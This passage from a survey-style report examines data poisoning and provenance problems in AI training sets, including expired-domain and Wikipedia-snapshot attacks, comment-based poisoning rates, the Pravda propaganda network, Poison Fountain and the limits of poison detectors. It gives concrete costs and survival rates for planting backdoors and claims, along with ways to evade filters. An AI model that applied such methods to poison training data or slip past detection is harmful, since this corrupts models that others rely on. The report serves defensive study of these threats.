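Many large image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption, because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright. Anyone training on it must download the pictures from their original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that an address may by then return a different picture from the one the publisher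 saw. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired name controls what every address on it returns.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a 2022 check of every domain in ten datasets distributed as lists of image URLs. Expired domains had hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images, and the oldest datasets had the highest shares. An attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in any one of the ten datasets for $60 a year or less. COYO-700M already had expired domains on the day it was released, because its publisher had spent nearly a year collecting it.

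An old list is a risk only if people still download from it. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as a dataset user only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests. More than 800 downloads met this test in six months. The team also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in its own copy of LAION-400M. This made a model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

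They found no sign that anyone had used the method. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original pictures, only one domain had both changed owners and started returning something else, an advertisement. Their search of LAION-400M was less thorough, covering a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image.

### Edits that outlive their correction

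Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The program visits articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of a visit to within about 30 minutes.

The researchers estimated conservatively that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They calculated this from their timing errors and how long editors took to revert edits during an 18-month period, without making any test edits. Estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were higher than the English estimate.

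The 6.5% is easier to interpret as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. The team acknowledges that Wikipedia would block an account long before it had vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles. The figure may be too low for a careful attacker, because the reversion times come only from edits that somebody reverted, and a subtle false statement that no editor notices doesn't need to be timed.

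### What the publishers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the datasets' publishers before releasing their results. The publishers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of the larger LAION-5B, then added image hashes. The team also wrote an option for the most popular download tool to check each image against its hash. Three later datasets, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no such hashes.

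For Wikipedia, the team proposed visiting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. The team estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Checking hashes can greatly shrink a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Nearly all of the other 1.8 million changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize and recompress pictures and the team had found almost nothing suspicious in this dataset. A user who checks every hash would therefore discard about 62% of the available images to prevent an attack that nobody has yet observed.

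### From a comment box to a training set

Wikipedia and lists of links make up a small part of language models' training data. Graf and colleagues studied the rest of the web, where strangers can often add text to a page by leaving a comment. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that such a comment ends up in a finished training set. It splits the comment's path into the set into steps, measures the share of pages that pass each one, and multiplies the shares.

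The team sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and searched their code for signs of comment software. It then replaced comments in saved copies of the pages with poisoned questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and posted nothing on real sites. Finally, it ran the copies through the text extractor and filters that the Olmo 3 developers had used.

| Step | Share of pages that pass | Share of the original sample left |
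|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Only 5.5% of the pages that reach the last three steps pass all three. Since each attempt has an overall chance of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set would take 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because that many documents had been enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in the earlier experiments.

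Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who visited only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 attempts. Many comment sections require an account, however, which the overall chance of 0.13% does not take into account. In a separate count by the same team, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If comments on those pages survive equally often, the overall chance falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts on random pages rises above 800,000. The 23% is only a rough guide because the two counts are inconsistent, with about 6,200 pages (3.4%) in the main sample having comment sections, compared with 372,883 in the separate count. The account requirement would also slow attackers down more than it would stop them, since many sites let anyone create an account.

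The bigger difficulty is the target of 250 documents, because comments are short. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment held 420,000 tokens in all, while a comment of 37.5 words has around 50. Supplying as many tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or more than six million attempts on random pages. Gibberish is also poorly suited to comments because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish poison survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Comments therefore seem best suited to spreading opinions, but the larger models in the same study mostly lost this kind of poison during post-training.

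HALFLIFE probably overstates the chance that a poisoned comment reaches the crawl. The comments that the team replaced had already passed each site's spam filter and moderators and stayed up until the crawler came, which a new comment would still have to do. The later steps reflect one developer's filters, and other developers' may be stricter or looser. Letting a language model revise the poison over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed, did not significantly improve survival.

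Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with the 0.067% of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The comparison gives a sense of how much of the web strangers can write to. However, their figure is a share of crawled pages before filtering, and reaching it would require a comment on every page that has a comment section, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus.

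Advertisements, which also put a stranger's text on other people's pages, did not work as a poisoning route. The team examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them displayed their contents in a separate frame that text extraction can't read. The few that added text to the page contained automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

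### Wrong labels in test sets

Developers judge image classifiers on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label. Five paid workers then reviewed every flagged example in most of the datasets, and a sample of them in the two largest. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

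About half of the flags were correct. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The rate was 5.8% for ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition.

These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with suggestions from models, and found about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one of ImageNet's thousand categories, and 3.8% showed none.

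Even a complete check does not settle which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling of the same images and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new set and 15.7% according to the older one. The two sets agree for only 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

Audits of newer test sets for language models report much higher rates, but they differ greatly in how their items were selected. *SALUS* (2026) covers BIRD, in which a model must turn a question into a database query. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cover two sets of programming tasks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions.

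| Test set | Items examined | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534, drawn at random | 68 (34%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, which one model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, which an automatic filter had flagged | 200 by one review and 249 by another |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 | 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

Only the BIRD figure is a straightforward estimate for a whole test set. It comes from 200 randomly chosen tasks, so the true share of faulty tasks is probably between 27% and 41%. The maintainers later updated BIRD but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

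The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a poor estimate for the whole set, because models are more likely to fail impossible tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. Guo found that among the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 standard classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. People who build "hard" test sets from whatever current models fail therefore collect errors too. Guo found that 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

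*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model whose developers audited their own tests, notes that an audit starting from models' failures also misses defects in items that all the models answer "correctly". If a wrong answer is common enough on the web, the answer key and every model may share it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Faulty tests can raise a model's score as well as lower it, because some accept incomplete solutions.

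Zhai and colleagues confirmed only 668 Humanity's Last Exam questions as originally published. They revised another 1,143, but not all of these had wrong answers, because a revision could be as small as a correction to the notation. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version. Part of that gain may be circular, because language models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, though human experts made the final decisions.

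Missing labels are harder to count than wrong ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four datasets in which people had drawn boxes around objects. The new labels covered 40% more objects in COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and 60% more in KITTI, which contains street scenes. Most of the additions were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and KITTI's original annotators had deliberately left some regions out. Counting only larger objects that annotators clearly agreed on reduced the missing boxes in KITTI from 57.4% of the original number to 2.4%. Expert reviewers found that the new labels still missed between 3.8% and 11.6% of visible objects.

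Wrong labels seem to distort scores more than rankings. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet left the order of the models unchanged, and Penquitt and colleagues found that rankings were largely stable. This is reassuring for somebody choosing between models, but less so for a hospital or carmaker that needs to know how often a model is wrong. Most of these audits also provide little information about training data. Penquitt and colleagues did relabel some training images, including all 7,481 of KITTI's, but Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training images, which far outnumber its validation images.

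### Missing licences and undeclared data

A licence is part of a dataset's provenance because it records what the owner allows others to do with the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections for fine-tuning language models. Legal and AI experts guided the work, and annotators traced each dataset's sources, licences and conditions. The experts chose popular collections, so the audit leaves out obscure datasets, whose records may well be worse.

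Later audits cover far more datasets but examine each one less closely. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) used the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked a smaller group for the files themselves and found that 96.5% of 3,338 datasets had no licence file and 34.7% had no README, the file that usually describes a dataset.

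A dataset without a licence file may still have a licence, since uploaders can state one in a label on the dataset's page. But *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that uploaders choose these labels themselves. If somebody copies a restricted dataset and labels the copy as free to use, an automated audit that follows the labels from dataset to model to application will find them consistent. A person has to check the original source to catch the error, so the smaller audit of 2023 is still useful.

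Developers have named the training datasets for only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Anyone who discovered poison in a public dataset would have no record of which of the remaining models were trained on it. The share may be higher among models that people actually use, because only 7.7% of the 1.92 million have received even one "like" and many are probably personal experiments. *Don't Trust the Label* adds that developers who declare their data may handle licences better or worse than those who don't, so results from the 7.1% may not hold for the others.

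### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions, included links to child sexual abuse material. The dataset had been public for well over a year. The researchers compared hashes of the images with hashes of known abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 cases. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups.

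Hash matching finds only images that someone has already reported, and the researchers could not compare images whose links had stopped working by 2023. Both numbers are therefore minimum counts. The cleaned list does not remove copies that people had already downloaded or change models that had already trained on them.

### Machine-written text in web crawls

Text from language models is now common enough on the web to affect the provenance of any new crawl, because a model may have written a page that names a human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The study used 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, going back to January 2019. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6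 points a year in the two years before.

Programs that detect machine-written text make many mistakes, so the share of pages that a detector flags is not the true share. If p is the true share, then

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that the detector catches. Suppose a detector flags 27% of English pages, with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Then p = (27 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and a second detector for English.

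Language models wrote hardly any web text before 2022, so the study used crawls from before then to measure false positives. Its main detector had been set to flag only 1% of human text in laboratory tests, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages in these crawls and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The study corrected for these false positives.

| Kind of page | Estimated share with machine-written text, August 2026 |
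|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Sites that the rest of the web links to most | 11.6% |
| Sites that the rest of the web links to least | 27.5% |

The figure for pages without English is the least reliable, because the detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in the multilingual tests and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test covered. The English figure is more reliable but may be too low, because the correction assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent, and they tend to miss the same machine-written pages.

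The 24% estimate includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, and it doesn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the web is unreliable. It also doesn't give the share in a training set. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, but a developer's filters would remove many more. The study did not test whether those filters would favour fluent machine-written prose or reject it.

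A random sample of five million pages is large enough to estimate a share of 24%, but it could easily miss a small amount of poison. If 250 of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix were poisoned, a random sample of 5.1 million documents would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. A sample the size of Graf and colleagues' would have a 1.4% chance, and somebody would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

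## Reported incidents and campaigns

Poisoned data is hard to find by sampling a web crawl, so most evidence of real attempts comes from people who noticed something odd and published it. Some of these reports document intent to influence AI models. Others show that poisoned data reached a dataset a model may have trained on. Very few include tests of whether a released model changed as a result, although news coverage often treats evidence of intent as proof that a model was affected.

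### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It launched in April 2022. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. These details come from a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The AI Incident Database preserves the full text as *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

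The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 20,273 articles per 48 hours in a sample that left out some of the busiest sites. Output may have fallen since then. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found over 800,000 articles on the network's German site in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

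Almost nobody reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. This low readership is the main reason for thinking that the network is aimed at machines, but that is only an inference. The American Sunlight Project's own researchers wrote of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but it does not say that he runs the network.

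Evidence of intent is better for a different Russian operation. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. A plan for Germany mentioned 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Bloomberg used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, according to Головне в Україні's *Bloomberg*, a Ukrainian version of the same story. The files show what the agency hoped to do but not that it worked, and "training" may have meant only getting chatbots to find the pages in a search.

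### What chatbots repeated

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. An answer that repeated the claim but urged caution still counted as a repeat. The published total combines all three kinds of prompt, including the 150 malicious ones, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary question got a false answer.

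NewsGuard states in its summary that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". This goes much further than its test, in which the chatbots cited 92 of them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, eight times each, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim, and all of these were responses to prompts about obscure claims rather than widely debunked ones. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than successful manipulation.

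The 34 citations found by Alyukov and colleagues could come from only four or five prompts, because nearly all came from Microsoft's Copilot, which gave much the same answer each time. Manipulation can also create the data void it fills, since an invented event has no mainstream coverage. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think it would be more selective than Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin sources wholesale.

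For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and the share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

The highest figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on questions chosen because mainstream media had not covered the topic.

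| Audit | Answers | Repeated or supported a contested or false claim | Cited the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 33.6% | 12.4% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Not measured | Two links |
| NDR, via Centrum.cz | 30 | Not given | Two answers |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% | Not given |

Most of the spread probably comes from the choice of questions and from what counts as repeating a claim. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rate to about a third for Mistral and a fifth for Claude. These lower rates still come from questions chosen to find a weakness, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often real users ask such questions.

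### Training or live search

Most of these chatbots could search the web while answering. A bad search result can make one answer wrong without changing the model, whereas poisoned training data alters the weights. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, weeks before NewsGuard published its results. That was too soon for a released model to have been trained on the article, so the chatbot must have found it by searching.

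Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed points to live search rather than poisoned training data.

Search results are easier to clean up than weights, since a company can block a website immediately, but blocking may change a model's answers less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude still agreed with the claim about as often, in 13 answers compared with 10 before, perhaps because other sites carried the same stories.

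The most direct evidence on training data is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, which investigates influence operations for the Atlantic Council think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl holds about two billion items, so 40,000 articles would be 0.002% of one crawl. If one in eighty survived filtering, as in the Olmo 3 pipeline, about 500 would reach a training set.

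Five hundred Pravda articles should have much less effect on any one answer than the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor. Those documents all taught the same response to a trigger that appeared nowhere else, while the articles cover many subjects, most of which other news sites also cover. The articles could matter more for a story that only Pravda carries.

DFRLab could not test whether Pravda articles had changed a model, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of those articles existed. When given the opening of a January 2023 RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. This is good evidence that the model was trained on Russian state propaganda, but it does not show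 that the model was trained on Pravda articles or that it would assert the RT article's claims when a user asks. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that full retraining is the only fix. The laboratory evidence doesn't support the claim about retraining, because further training on clean data weakened several planted behaviours.

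*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian benchmark that tests models without web search, so its results reflect more closely what the models have learned. It tested 60 models on 75 questions in three languages. Claude models scored highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. The judge was a Claude model, which may have raised the Claude models' scores, although disinformation experts had validated it. More importantly, the benchmark can't separate Pravda's influence from that of other Russian media or from differences in post-training. Isolating Pravda's influence would require a copy of the model trained without the network's articles.

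Some developers exclude the Pravda network's domains from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one open model. The network's claims can still arrive by other routes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources. The public evidence therefore establishes that Pravda's text reached a common source of training data, and makes intent likely, but it does not show that the text changed a model's weights.

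### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, openly asks website owners to serve faulty material to AI crawlers, including code that looks correct but contains subtle errors. Its statement of purpose, which users quote in the forum thread *Poison Fountain*, begins by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who warns about the dangers of AI. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) describes a more everyday motive, retaliation by site owners against crawlers that ignore opt-out notices and overload small websites.

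Supporters in the thread disagree about what poisoning should achieve. One compares it to copy protection, since companies would get bad data unless they paid for good data. Another hopes that making AI worse for a while will give people time to stop it altogether.

The group wants to supply a terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, so 24 days' output would match Olmo 3's pretraining data in size. But most of what a crawler collects never reaches a training set, and developers can block a known source. Subtly broken code is probably harder to filter out than gibberish, because it looks like ordinary buggy code.

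The protest may harm the wrong people. DFRLab notes that smaller developers and open-weight projects rely more on public crawls and tend to filter them less strictly, so they are more exposed than the large companies that provoked the protest. A programmer could also copy a planted error from an AI assistant into software that other people depend on. One forum user seems to see this kind of harm as useful, writing that a loss of trust in language models' output "cannot come soon enough".

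Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are hard for a person to see, but they push an image generator trained on the pictures towards a false association, such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog. In the researchers' own experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. The researchers said they wanted to make unlicensed training data expensive enough that companies would prefer to pay for licences. Like Poison Fountain, Nightshade may also harm people who never took an artist's work without permission, such as researchers who download a public collection.

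Nobody appears to have measured an effect of Poison Fountain or Nightshade on a released model. Tool downloads and terabytes served measure only effort. To show an effect, someone would need to find the planted errors in a model's output and rule out the many ordinary sources of the same mistakes.

### Malware in a model repository

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, but added instructions to run an extra program. On Windows, that program downloaded software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

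The fake OpenAI repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly identical malicious code, all uploaded two weeks earlier. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

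Some press coverage reasonably called this an AI supply-chain attack, but it was not data poisoning. Harmful code runs on the computer of the person who downloads it and can do damage before the model answers any questions. Poisoned data leaves that computer unharmed but affects what a model learns, and the harm comes later through the model's answers or actions. The defences also differ, because a malware scanner can inspect a program for suspicious commands but would not flag a false sentence in a text file. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe their machines and change their passwords, but neither step would repair a poisoned model.

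A hash would have given little protection here. The program fetched its instructions from a separate website, so the attacker could change the malware without altering any file in the repository, and the hashes would still have matched. A digital signature from OpenAI would have established provenance and let users tell the real release from the copy.

### The Surgisphere data

The clearest case of doubtful data affecting a decision is a drug study that did not involve AI. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published the study, which linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against Covid-19, to a higher risk of death. The hospital records came from Surgisphere, a private company whose founder co-wrote the study. In response to the study, the World Health Organization paused part of a major clinical trial and restarted it on 3 June, according to Research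 Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*.

After other researchers questioned the data, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel arranged an independent review to establish where the records had come from, as they describe in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020). Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements and confidentiality, according to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*. The three authors then withdrew the paper because they could no longer vouch for the data.

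The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second Surgisphere study at the same time, on heart drugs in 8,910 Covid-19 patients at 169 hospitals. The retraction notice, which TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* summarises, says the authors had not had access to the raw data and could not give it to an outside auditor.

Both papers were retracted because nobody independent could trace their records to a hospital. The retractions did not require proof that anyone had invented the records. Two leading journals had already accepted the papers, so peer review was no substitute for tracing the data. Simulations face a similar risk. A modeller who took a death rate from the *Lancet* paper in late May would have had a precise number and a respectable citation, but no way to check where the number came from.

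### No confirmed backdoor in a released model

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in a released language model and traced it to web pages that outsiders planted. Researchers have planted such backdoors in their own models, and Pravda and Poison Fountain show that people are willing to put bad material where crawlers will find it.

The lack of reported backdoors is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker has good reason to keep the trigger secret and use it rarely. A user who sets off the trigger by accident may take the result for an ordinary mistake. Most developers publish too little of their training data for outsiders to trace such a result to its source, and a company that found a backdoor in its own model might fix it without telling anyone.

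The lack of reports is more reassuring if a backdoor would probably have been discovered. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that at least one released model has such a backdoor. If there were an 80% chance that a real one would have been found and reported by now, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. If the chance were only 5%, the estimate would fall only to 9.5%. The lower chance seems more realistic for a rare trigger known only to the attacker.

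Planted opinions and false facts are easier to look for because they need no secret trigger. Failing to find them is therefore stronger evidence that they are absent, provided the auditors ask about the right topics and turn web search off.

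## Tests of data filters, poison detectors and tracing tools

Developers can check data for poison before training, even if they cannot tell whether anyone has tried to poison the model. Users who download a finished model can scan it for backdoors, and if the training data is public, they can use tracing tools to search it for the source of a suspicious answer. Researchers have tested all of these defences, mostly against poison they made themselves.

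### What ordinary cleaning removes

Developers clean web text to make their models more useful. The Olmo 3 pipeline does this with rules, a language check, duplicate removal and a quality classifier. The language check keeps a page if a small classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being English and the page contains at least two very common English words.

Graf and colleagues note that developers designed the filters to remove poor text, not to catch attackers. Fluent poison has none of the faults that the filters are meant to remove. In their test, 5.5% of pages with a poisoned comment passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments, a difference they do not consider significant. Removing duplicates did not affect survival. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia received a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its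 topic.

The filters score each page as a whole, so a short comment under a long article barely changes the result. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or treating a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the last crawl. They tested neither idea. Removing all comments would be simpler but would also remove many useful answers.

Having a language model rewrite each page seems useful against strange strings of characters but much less useful against propaganda, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. In Graf and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, which removed nearly all the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. A third kind of poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer. After rewriting, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only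 6.7%. A model can't learn the backdoor from a document without the trigger, though the document is still bad training data.

### Rare poison and false alarms

A purpose-built detector would have to find very few poisoned documents among a great many clean ones. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of the poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean documents. Then

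poisoned documents left = 1% × 250 = 2.5

clean documents discarded = 0.1% × 1 billion = 1 million

This is an excellent result for training, because two or three poisoned documents remain and the developer loses only a thousandth of the clean data. The loss could still matter if the detector mostly flags unusual text, because the million discarded documents might then include much of the dataset's material on a rare language or a technical subject.

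The same result is of little use for identifying the attacker, and a developer could remove almost all the poison without learning that there had been an attack. Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned, and reading all the flagged documents at one minute each would take a person about eight years of full-time work.

The catch rate a developer needs also depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker publishes. If there are n, a detector must catch more than a fraction 1 − 100/n of them to leave fewer than 100.

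| Poisoned documents in the dataset | Catch rate needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | Over 60% |
| 1,000 | Over 90% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can therefore respond to a better detector by publishing more. However, the survival rate that Graf and colleagues reported implies that getting 10,000 comments into a training set would take nearly eight million attempts on random pages.

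The target of 100 comes from one simple backdoor, the gibberish one that Souly and colleagues could not plant with 100 documents, so it is not a safety limit. The backdoor that ran an attacker's command needed far more poison, while a false claim about an obscure drug might need less. The 99% catch rate is also an assumption, because researchers can measure a detector only on poison they have, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could keep rewording a document until it passed.

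### Removing a known topic

Filtering works much better when the developer knows what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant documents.

They began with 24,453 documents on the subject and had a language model extract the key terms. The filter then flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms. In pretraining, the team removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the total. For a later stage of training on 50 billion tokens, they tried both removing everything flagged, which removed 9.36% of the documents, and having a classifier review the flagged documents first, which removed only 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much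 computing as the training.

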